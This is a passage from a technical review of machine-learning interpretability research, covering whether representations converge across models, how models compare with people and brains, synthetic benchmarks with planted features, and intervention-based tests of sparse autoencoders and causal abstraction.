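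Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself may have removed the trend. The chance level of CKA varies between layers and is highest where the activations spread over many directions. When only the best score across all layers is kept, the layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, even if other layers match better. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.25. A larger model has a best score of 0.46, but one of its layers raises the threshold to 0.32, so its calibrated score is 0.21, lower than the small model's.

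They measured how CKA changes with size in four families of language models, using the average rank correlation between the score and the model's size:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend held only in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers instead chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration didn't reverse the CKA trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

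Their explanation is incomplete because the trend on LLaMA-1 also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the best score, an outcome they hadn't predicted. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

The same paper reports that limiting extreme activation values before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues had done, can reverse the trend with model size. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with size when extreme values were limited (trends of 0.70 and 0.84, respectively) but fell when they were not (−1.00 and −0.92). So neighbour overlap remains after calibration, but its trend can still depend on how researchers prepare the data.

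### Coarse and fine agreement

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) notes that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, compares the whole arrangement of items and takes distances into account. To separate these two differences, the paper introduces a measure that covers all the items but ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network using links with the smallest possible total length (a *minimum spanning tree*), then counts the links that two models share. After calibration, this score also generally rose with model size.

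They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the models agree about its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A(i,j) - \log D_B(i,j)|}{t}\right)$$

$D_A(i,j)$ is the rescaled distance between items $i$ and $j$ in model $A$, and a smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. At $t = 0.1$, a link whose length differs by 10% between the models gets a weight of 0.39. With this setting, the average score fell to 35% of its unweighted value, and a similarly weighted version of neighbour overlap fell to 39%. Some drop was inevitable because no weight exceeds 1. The rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the drop.

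The evidence that models agree about the whole arrangement of items is weaker than it looks, because the minimum spanning tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that two models shared.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether neighbour overlap extends to fine distinctions. With only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree simply because there is nothing closer to choose. When the researchers kept $k$ at ten and enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned pictures, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They illustrate the drop with a picture of a car. With more items to choose from, the vision model picks a car in the same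 pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, had much higher overlaps on the large collections, from 0.35 to 0.62.

The overlap between images and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the collapse in overlap at ten neighbours is at least partly a change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. Their argument is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion, that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. The gains from longer captions levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

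Vision and language models agree at the level of broad categories, which make up most of the lists used in labelled-concept tests. Many features without names probably represent finer distinctions within those categories, which limits how far the evidence of convergence can support these tests.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Two language models can also seem similar for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode questions in similar ways but work out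 the answers differently.

Models were also more alike on questions most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. If networks became alike by representing the world correctly, we would expect them to be more alike on the questions they can answer.

As a control, Usama and Chang compared the same architectures with random weights. These untrained networks scored as more similar to each other than the trained ones did, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The scores are uncalibrated, so width may have inflated them, but untrained networks also shared more of their five nearest neighbours (59%, compared with 44% for trained networks and less than 1% expected by chance).

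The likely reason is that all the networks receive the same text and process it in similar ways. Even a random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so questions with similar wording or formatting stay close together in any such network, whatever it has learned.

Shuffling would not expose this problem. Two random networks are similar because they receive the same question, so their similarity disappears when researchers shuffle the questions for one of them. They would therefore pass Gröger and colleagues' test easily. To show that similarity comes from learning, researchers also need to compare trained networks with random ones. The problem is probably smaller for pictures and captions, because an untrained vision model and an untrained language model receive very different inputs.

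Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data rather than a common model of reality. The control supports the first claim for overall similarity, but it doesn't show what the remaining similarity consists of. Random networks might group questions by length and punctuation, while trained ones group them by subject. Training could then make the agreement between models more meaningful even if the total score falls. Usama and Chang did find a little shared information of this more meaningful kind. A probe that learned to predict which of one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome.

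### Comparing models with people

None of these experiments compares models with people, and models can resemble each other without resembling people. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, measured both kinds of similarity for abstract words such as "justice". They repeated psychology experiments in which people listed whatever a word brought to mind. In one, 21 language models each listed four properties for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the properties into sensation and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. The researchers then measured how closely the mix of categories for each word matched the mix in people's answers. They also repeated an experiment in which people rated words on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality.

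| Task | Best model compared with people | One group of people compared with another |
|---|---|---|
| List properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List properties of 236 abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The figures are correlations. When the models listed properties, they gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and models from different companies were much closer to one another than to people. Translation may explain part of the gap between models and people, because the first set of words came from a German study and the models saw them in English, but the second experiment gave a similar result.

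In the rating task, agreement was much better and improved with model size. A probe resembles this task because the researcher supplies the dimension. A model can do well on such a test even if it organises the subject differently when nobody supplies the dimensions. Labelled-concept tests may therefore make models look more human than they are. However, the listing task measured what models wrote, and their style of answering may not reflect how they represent words internally.

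*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on idioms, sarcasm and slang, reports that models' ratings of sentences matched people's fairly well. The pattern of similarities between sentences matched less well between models and people, and models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

Some studies find that models form categories differently from people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked people and eight language models to judge emotional situations on 17 dimensions, such as those psychologists use to tell anger from fear. The models reproduced the broad layout of 15 human emotions but separated them much more sharply than people did. They also agreed with one another more than different groups of people did about what a typical case of each emotion is. With ordinary words, models can separate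 categories less sharply than people do. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) reports that some language models represent categories only weakly and often rely on associations instead, as if "dog" were tied more closely to "leash" than to "animal".

There is also evidence that models' judgements closely match people's, especially about perception. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which GPT models judged the similarity of colours and musical notes. The judgements reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which people arrange pitches.

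### Comparing models with brains

Huh and colleagues cited similarities between networks and brains as further support. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if better models approach an ideal representation and brains share it, the factors that bring models closer to it should also make them more similar to brains.

Pinier and colleagues review many studies in which language models' activations predicted brain activity while people read or listened. They warn that superficial properties such as sentence length can inflate these results. Their own study used abstract patterns to avoid this. They recorded the brain activity of 25 people who completed sequences of icons in patterns such as ABCDDCBA, and gave eight language models the same task in words. People were right 82% of the time. Three models with about 70 billion parameters scored 75 to 82%, and the other five scored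 below 40%.

For each model, the researchers chose the layer that best separated the eight types of pattern. They calculated how different each pair of patterns was in that layer and in people's brain signals, recorded from the front of the head as their eyes settled on each icon. The correlations between the two sets of differences ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 across models, averaging 0.21. Signals recorded at rest or around the button press gave average correlations slightly below zero, as expected if the positive correlations reflected reasoning about the patterns.

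This is weak evidence. Eight patterns make only 28 pairs, and the p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so none of the correlations was statistically significant. The eight models also don't provide eight independent tests, since the researchers compared them all with the same averaged brain signals. And because the researchers defined the patterns, even a strong correlation couldn't have shown whether the models had other features that people lack.

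### Training data made by people

Agreement between two models is strong evidence only if they learned from independent sources, and vision and language models often learn from the same websites. Someone who adds a photograph of a bridge to Wikipedia has chosen the bridge as the subject, centered it in the frame, and named it in the caption. The picture and the caption both reflect that choice, so a vision model and a language model may group bridges together simply because people do. Koepke and colleagues say that agreement about broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data".

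Agreement between models is weak evidence that their categories are natural if models that had only copied those categories from people would agree almost as often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models would agree on broad categories with probability 0.95 if the categories were natural and 0.90 if they were copied. Observing agreement then multiplies the odds in favour of natural categories over copied ones by only $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$.

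Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that agreement between models also depends on the amount of data. They compared language models with models that turn text into vectors for search and similar tasks. Agreement was higher for common English words than for rare ones, and it varied roughly as expected if each model's error for a word shrank with the square root of the word's frequency. Bangachev et al. interpret the disagreement about rare words as noise that more data would reduce, which is consistent with the models sharing an underlying structure. But the result also means that models currently agree most about the things people mention most often, which people are more likely to have labelled.

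Bangachev and colleagues also trained SAEs on vision and language models, and found that the lists of active units often agreed better across the two kinds of model than the raw activations did. They suggest that the models share a set of attributes that objects either have or lack. This result is some evidence that models share individual features, but it doesn't show whether people have names for them.

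Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue on philosophical grounds that similarity between models doesn't settle what either model represents. They use a problem the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. A mental state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light. We could say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "a dog, or a horse in poor light" and is always right. Even if two models agreed perfectly about which pictures are alike, this question would remain open for both. Landau and Keren think the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that models are aligned but rejects the idea that they are converging on an underlying reality.

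Shared data could even lead models to agree on a feature that people lack. Suppose translated text uses certain common words slightly more often than text by native writers, and readers never notice. Two language models could both learn and use this difference because it helps them predict the next word. Both would then represent a real property of the text, but no benchmark based on human concepts would contain it. If some of method B's twenty nameless components were of this kind, convergence would be an argument for giving B credit for them.

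### What would justify tests with human labels

Ranking interpretability methods by how well they find labelled concepts is reliable if people have labels for nearly everything a model represents, or if methods that are better at finding labelled features are also better at finding unlabelled ones. Overall similarity scores don't measure whether either condition holds. When Koepke and colleagues compared models on pictures and long captions, three broad directions accounted for 80% of the weight in centered kernel alignment (CKA), one such score. Agreement on a related measure peaked at 0.75 with those three directions and fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the rest. Two models could therefore get a high CKA score even if most of their features differed. Both models could also differ from people in the same way.

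Better evidence would start from a model's features rather than from a list of concepts. Researchers could randomly sample features that affect the model's output and count how many closely match concepts already on a benchmark. If 190 out of 200 did, the true share would probably be between 91% and 97%. A ten-point lead on the benchmark is safe to trust if the share exceeds about 91%, so this result would be just enough. Because near misses can look like close matches, researchers would have to check each match on unusual cases as well as typical ones. They would also have to repeat the test on an untrained network to find out how many matches came from the text alone.

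The result would apply only to models with similar training. If a language model passed, that would be weak evidence about a model trained on protein structures. Drawing the sample is also hard, because researchers would need a method that finds a model's features without favouring familiar ones, and they don't yet know which methods do this.

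## Testing methods on models whose features are known

Researchers can find out which methods favour familiar features by running them on a model whose features are already known, because the researchers built the model or generated its training data. They can then compare everything a method returns with the true list of features, which can include features that have no name. If method B's twenty nameless components matched planted features, B would get full credit for them. But researchers still have to choose which features to plant, and that choice can favour some methods as much as a list of labels does.

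### Planted directions

The simplest version uses no language model. In SynthSAEBench, a program generates each 768-dimensional activation by adding a few of 16,384 known feature directions in varying amounts. Some features are about 800 times as common as others. Some tend to occur together, and some exclude one another, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal.

To score an SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair its units one to one with the true features, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity. The score is the average absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. For example, suppose there are two perpendicular features, and one unit has similarities of 0.90 and 0.44 with them while the other has 0.80 and 0.60. Both units are closest to the first feature, but only one can be paired with it, so the score is (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. An SAE therefore can't score well by finding the same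 feature many times.

The benchmark exposed a fault in Matching Pursuit SAEs that would be hard to see in a real model. These SAEs choose their active units one at a time, taking the unit that best fits what is left of the activation. They reconstructed activations better than any other design, so a researcher who had only the reconstruction error would have ranked them first, but they recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, the other designs became worse at reconstruction. Matching Pursuit became better at it while recovering the features less well, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions.

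However, the planted features are straight directions and few are present at once, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and note that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Such settings can affect the ranking of SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs usually recovered the directions best, but ordinary SAEs did so when each feature's strength varied more between samples.

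Bhalla and colleagues dropped the assumption that features are straight directions and built activations from eight kinds of shape, including spheres, doughnut-shaped surfaces and Möbius strips. Each activation is the sum of one point from each of a few shapes, which they rescaled so that no shape dominated the reconstruction error. Their method, which groups units by their joint activity, recovered the planted shapes at various levels of sparsity. This is a fairer test for curved features, but mathematicians have already named and described these shapes, and each activation is still a sum of a few separate parts.

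### Programs turned into networks

Planted directions test whether a method finds features, but not whether it finds how a network computes with them. Testing this requires a network that runs a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting networks are very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition.

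Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to follow such programs. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they ran the network on one input but gave a component the activation it would have had on another input. They made the same swap in the program and penalised any difference between the two outputs. This penalty alone would miss some interference from unassigned components. For example, one could add the input to the result and another could subtract it again. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of unassigned components and penalised any change in the output.

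The collection has 86 networks. One follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence like "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed an apple to" with "Mary". The others follow compiled programs. The researchers used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that carries out a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervention, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients (how the output responds to very small changes). Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that people had worked out by hand, hadn't shown which of the two was better.

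But the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they followed the programs perfectly. Subnetwork Probing may therefore have done worse because of how they built the networks. There is also slight doubt about which components belong to the true circuits, because some components outside the intended circuits affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them. They note, however, that zeroing is widely considered unreliable.

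For *MIB*, a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods and variants on the Mary-and-John task, both in a network trained to follow a known circuit and in GPT-2. This allows a direct check on whether rankings carry over from one network to the other. In the network with the known circuit, the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Exact patching, which measures the effect of each connection by intervening on it, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random guesses. In GPT-2, where the score measures how closely the chosen circuits reproduce the model's behaviour, exact patching did best.

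Across all ten methods, the two rankings have a correlation of about zero, or about 0.35 without exact patching. Part of the disagreement may come from using different scores, and Mueller and colleagues say they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Even so, a researcher who picked a method for GPT-2 by its score on the built network would have ruled out the one that scored best on GPT-2.

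In all these cases, people choose the algorithm or ask a language model to write it, as Gupta and colleagues did for 26 of their programs. Every step has a short description in a programming language, so the networks contain nothing like an alien representation. Randomly generated programs would be less familiar. Each network also does only one simple task, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test SAEs on the networks because they have too few features.

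Most of MIB uses ordinary trained models, so the researchers had to guess how the models work. For two-digit addition, they hypothesised that models carry the one, as people do on paper. The test runs the model on 17 + 25 and copies in the supposed "carry" feature from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the researchers have found the feature, the model should answer 32. Every method did badly, with results at chance in Gemma 2 and the best alignment in Llama-3.1 giving the expected answer 65% of the time. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable, or may represent it non-linearly. They point out that a model's concepts may differ from those of a person doing the same task. Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that language models add using a helix makes this more plausible for addition.

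This part of the benchmark is therefore a labelled-concept test, although it uses interventions. SAE units did no better on it than individual neurons, and a method that learned its features from the hypothesised variables did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains from one team's non-linear methods in a later competition on the same benchmark.

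*Pando* (2026) trains models on a known decision tree and scores a method by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs, compared with questioning the model without looking inside. This avoids having to decide which component is the right one. A method could earn credit for a component that has no name but helped with the predictions, though people still decide what goes into the tree.

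### Board games

Models trained on games fall between networks built with known features and ordinary language models. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The researchers did not build any features into the models, but a program can work out the true board position after every move. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

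*Coverage* is the F1 score of the unit that best detects each property of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", averaged over all the properties. *Board reconstruction* measures how much of the position can be recovered from all the units that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal some property. A unit that is active only when there is a knight on f3 and the king has castled would help with reconstruction but add little to coverage, because it misses most knights on f3.

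| Game and score | Best SAE, random network | Best SAE, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Random networks scored far lower than trained ones here, unlike on auto-interpretability, because a network has to learn to compute the position from the moves. The high scores for probes show that the trained models contain information about the position. If an SAE has no unit for a knight on f3, the fault is therefore probably in the SAE, whereas in most labelled-concept tests the model might lack the concept. Larger SAEs also scored better on these measures, though not on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity.

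These scores don't cover everything the models represent, because researchers know the board position but not the model's features. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues chose the strategic properties, such as pins, from their own knowledge of chess, so a unit for a property that chess players have never named would score nothing. They acknowledge that the scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. The units usually tracked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, which doesn't always match labels for black and white. The researchers already knew about this mismatch, which had misled the first Othello study, so they avoided it by using only activations from just before White's moves.

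### A hidden variable planted in text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) planted a variable with no name in otherwise ordinary-looking text. A teacher language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations, at every token, along one of eight SAE directions. The directions were unrelated to one another and deliberately hard to recognise. The hidden variable was which direction was in use. At each step, it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small student model on the text alone.

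The right answer is what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden variable after reading the text so far. This observer knows the ring and how each direction changes the teacher's choice of words. If $b_{t-1}(i)$ is its belief that the variable was in state $i$, $T_{ij}$ is the chance of moving from $i$ to $j$, and $P_j(x_t)$ is the probability of the next token in state $j$, its new belief is

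$$b_t(j) \propto P_j(x_t) \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij}$$

Suppose the observer is certain of state 3, and the next token is ten times as likely in state 4 as in states 2 and 3. Before seeing the token, the observer gives state 3 a probability of 0.95 and states 2 and 4 a probability of 0.025 each. After seeing it, the observer gives state 4 about 0.20 and state 3 still 0.78.

A linear probe on the student's activations explained 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. It identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the observer. On the same documents, the probe figures were 41% and 52% for a control student trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other state at random, so most of this result doesn't depend on the ring.

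Jerpelea then averaged the student's activations for each state, using only the part of each document before the first change, because traces of the previous state alone could have created a ring. A circle with the states in their true order explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages, more than any of the other 2,519 orders. Eight points vary in at most seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them, so a circle explains 2/7 of the variance, or about 29%, on average over all orders. The ring is therefore probably real but weak. In the control students, the true order did no better than most others.

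The student learned a variable that nobody has a word for, and the experimenter knows exactly what it is. However, Jerpelea chose the ring, took the eight directions from an SAE, and found the pattern by fitting an order known in advance, so the study tested what the student learned, not whether an interpretability method could discover it. Researchers could train SAEs on the student and check whether any group of units tracks the eight states. They could also intervene on the student, which Jerpelea did not do, to find out how it uses the variable.

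### Labelling only some of the planted features

None of these benchmarks directly tests whether a method that is better at finding labelled features is also better at finding the rest. A test that did so could work as follows:

1. Researchers plant features of several forms, such as directions, circles and products of two properties, and make some common and others rare.
2. They release labels for some of the features. In one version they choose these at random, and in another they choose the broad, common ones that people would be likely to name.
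3. They score many methods on the labelled features and, separately, on the hidden ones.
4. For each pair of methods, they check whether the one that leads on the labelled features also leads on the hidden ones.

Labelled-concept tests would be a good guide to overall quality if the same method led in 95% of pairs, but useless for ranking if it led in only about half. Researchers should report pairs with different designs separately, since the condition for a safe ranking is most likely to fail in those comparisons.

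The score must also treat features of different forms equally. It could measure how well a small group of a method's components predicts each planted feature on new inputs. Researchers would have to choose the maximum group size, and a small limit would favour methods that represent a feature with few components. They could vary the limit to see whether the ranking of methods changes.

Chanin's audit of SAEBench comes closest to this test. Probing scores on common planted features predicted fairly well how closely an SAE matched the true directions overall, but scores on rare ones did not. Chanin also tried labels that didn't match any single feature, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both present", because a human concept like "the letter L" might combine separate features for capital and small letters. With 16 units per task, scores on combinations of common features correlated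 at 0.87 with overall quality, compared with 0.49 for single features. A label can therefore help rank SAEs even if it doesn't correspond to one of the model's own features.

This is encouraging for labelled-concept tests, but all the planted features were directions and Chanin chose the labelled ones at random. The results also depended on the artificial data. For spurious correlation removal, the correlation with overall quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of that data. Chanin couldn't test auto-interpretability because the activations didn't come from text that a language model could describe.

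Planting variables in text would remove that last limitation. Jerpelea suggests planting several at once, including hierarchical ones. Researchers could record every variable's state, release the labels for half of the variables, and run every standard test on the student.

### Whether results carry over

A method that works on models built to have known features may still fail on naturally trained ones. Researchers who train a network in the ordinary way can't be sure that it learned the algorithm they had in mind, but a network forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble an ordinary one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the interpretability of "model organisms", models trained to have a known property, depends strongly on the training procedure. A method's good score may therefore be due as much to that procedure as to the method itself. Barez and colleagues also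 consider it an open question whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound, because an SAE that fails when features are sparse directions is unlikely to work in a real language model. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about their networks. The argument works well against one common defence of SAEs, that they perform poorly only because real features aren't straight directions. No SAE design recovered all the planted directions, and several designs recovered almost none in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues.

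But a method's failure on a built model is informative only if that model is easier than a real one in every way that matters to the method. The small gradients in Gupta and colleagues' networks made them harder for some methods, and exact patching failed on one built network but did best on GPT-2. SynthSAEBench's features may also be more crowded than a real model's, which would make it harder in that respect. Its creators estimate that they are as crowded as a billion features would be in Gemma-2-2B, and nobody knows whether that model has so many.

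Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their results carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces patterns seen there, such as the success of Matryoshka SAEs. Much of the evidence for that success comes from SAEBench, where most tests use human concepts. Matryoshka SAEs therefore do well on both planted and labelled features, but this agreement doesn't show whether labelled tests rank methods correctly for a language model's unnamed features.

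## Testing by intervention and compression, without labels

Nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's features to check a method's answer against. Researchers can still test whether the structure a method describes produces the model's output. They can replace the original with the description, change one part of the structure and watch the output, or measure how far the description compresses the model. None of these tests requires naming the components, so method B's twenty nameless components could earn credit. But every test still depends on people's choices, and a useless description can often pass.

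### Matching the model's output

The simplest test of this kind is loss recovered, which SAEBench uses to measure how well a model still predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces one layer's activation. If the model's loss is 2.71 normally, 2.84 with the reconstruction and 10 with the layer set to zero, the score is about 0.98 out of 1. It is that high mainly because the model does so badly with the layer zeroed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher scale, the fraction of the original training needed to reach the same loss. The paper's own small language model finished training at 2.71 and had reached 2.84 after 27% of its training computation. The paper also cites a case where an SAE with 16 million units replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and the model then predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

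The average also hides the effect of rare features. If leaving out a feature raises the model's loss by 5 units on one token in 100,000, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. The score therefore depends heavily on which text the researcher chooses. A feature that is active only when a model detects signs of a test would hardly affect the score on ordinary web pages.

A perfect copy of the activation would score exactly 1 but explain nothing. Limiting the number of active units rules out a plain copy, but not the SAE that Karvonen and colleagues imagined, which has unlimited units and only one active at a time. To rule that out, a test must also take into account the size of the SAE's dictionary, which is its full set of directions.

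A replacement can also produce the right output differently from the model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but imitate what part of a layer computes, and put one into each of their model's four layers. Transcoders that had learned to work on one another's output raised the model's loss by as little as 0.32, but the same transcoders raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received the original model's activations as input. They had apparently learned to correct for one another's errors, which the model's own layers don't do. Researchers can catch this by testing a replacement under conditions that differ from its training.

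Some explanations can't replace a layer directly, so the test needs a second program to turn the explanation into an output. A high score may then be due to that program rather than the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, examined an earlier measure for image networks, in which this program has about a million adjustable numbers. The program chose the same class as the network 97.6% of the time when given random concepts, but only 9% of the time when given an explanation designed to be perfect. Kumar and Ahuja use a simple weighted sum instead, and check that scores get worse as they make an explanation more random. Their version covers only a network's final layer, which itself computes a weighted sum.

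### Changing a component and measuring the effect

Replacing a whole layer tests all of a method's components together. To find out whether one nameless component matters, researchers have to intervene on it. Pierucci and colleagues propose a procedure that leaves meaning until last:

1. Find an internal structure that recurs across prompts and datasets, and specify how to locate it.
2. Push the activation along this structure, or set the structure to a reference state, and measure some outcome. Make equally large changes in random directions for comparison.
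3. Fix the procedure and repeat it on new data.
4. Only then ask what the structure represents.

Intervening on random directions shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have caused. Retesting on new data helps rule out chance findings, which are a risk because a search without labels has so many candidates. Suppose researchers test 1,000 components against 20 outcomes each, and none has a real effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,000 of the 20,000 comparisons will look significant. About 50 of those will look significant again on new data, so the threshold also has to be stricter.

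A direction could still pass this test even if the model never uses it at the layer being tested. For example, some direction in a model's last layer makes the word "Paris" more likely. Pushing an earlier activation along that direction may reliably make the model write "Paris", while random directions won't. Researchers can check whether the model uses the direction at the earlier layer by removing the activation's existing component along it. If the output stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that component.

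The experimenter also has to choose which outcome to measure. Pierucci and colleagues point out that it needn't be a familiar one. It could be the probability that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a". An experimenter who measures only refusals will miss a component that affects which tool the model calls. Measuring the change in all the model's predictions avoids picking one outcome, but gives little weight to a rare change with serious consequences. The experimenter must also choose a reference state, because setting an activation to zero doesn't necessarily mean that the feature is absent.

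Interventions can also show that a component has no detectable effect on a model's output, even when its label describes its activity well. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial languages whose rules they knew. In one language, the operator comes before the numbers, so after "+ 3" the model must still write one more expression. One unit in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) was active exactly when one expression was missing. Menon and colleagues set the unit to its maximum, to zero, and to the negative of its maximum. In the four examples they list, the model should have written 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and it wrote the correct number at every setting.

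They found the same in a simplified version of English. One unit was active only on adjectives, but setting it to different values had almost no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on how often the sentences were grammatical. Both units would have scored very well on a labelled-concept test.

This doesn't show that the models ignore the count or the part of speech, because a model may store a count in several places, so that changing one of them makes no difference. The SAEs were also very sensitive to their training settings. Across settings, the average share of valid expressions with an SAE in place ranged from 0% to 99.9%. In what Menon and colleagues call a proof of concept, they added a training term that rewards causal effects, and the units then often did influence the output.

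### Testing an account of the whole computation

Intervening on one component at a time doesn't show how components work together. *Causal abstraction* tests an account of a whole computation. A researcher proposes a simple high-level model, along with a map from the network's activations to that model's variables, and checks whether interventions on the two have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

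$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model, $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the high-level model. The map $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the high-level variables. If the condition holds, running the altered network and translating the result gives the same values as running the altered high-level model.

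One of their examples has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The high-level model checks whether the first two inputs match ($B_1$) and whether the last two match ($B_2$), and outputs 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. In the network, two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. These are equal only when $x_1 = x_2$, so the pair corresponds to $B_1$, and another pair corresponds to $B_2$. For the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the first two match and the last two don't, so the output is 0. If we replace the second pair's activations with those from an input whose last two entries match, the network's output changes to 1, as the high-level model predicts.

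The definition takes the high-level model as given, so someone has to propose it. When Mueller and colleagues guessed that language models add by carrying the one, the test showed that the guess did badly, but not what the models did instead. A component that has no name can get credit only if someone first includes a variable for it. One way to avoid this requirement is to learn the high-level variables from the network, as *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* does.

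There may be more than one correct account. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task, which computes whether the first two inputs match and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Comparing the match result with the final answer gives $B_2$, so the second circuit translates exactly into the first. The two differ only in their choice of variables, much as "black" and "white" differ from "mine" and "theirs" in the Othello model.

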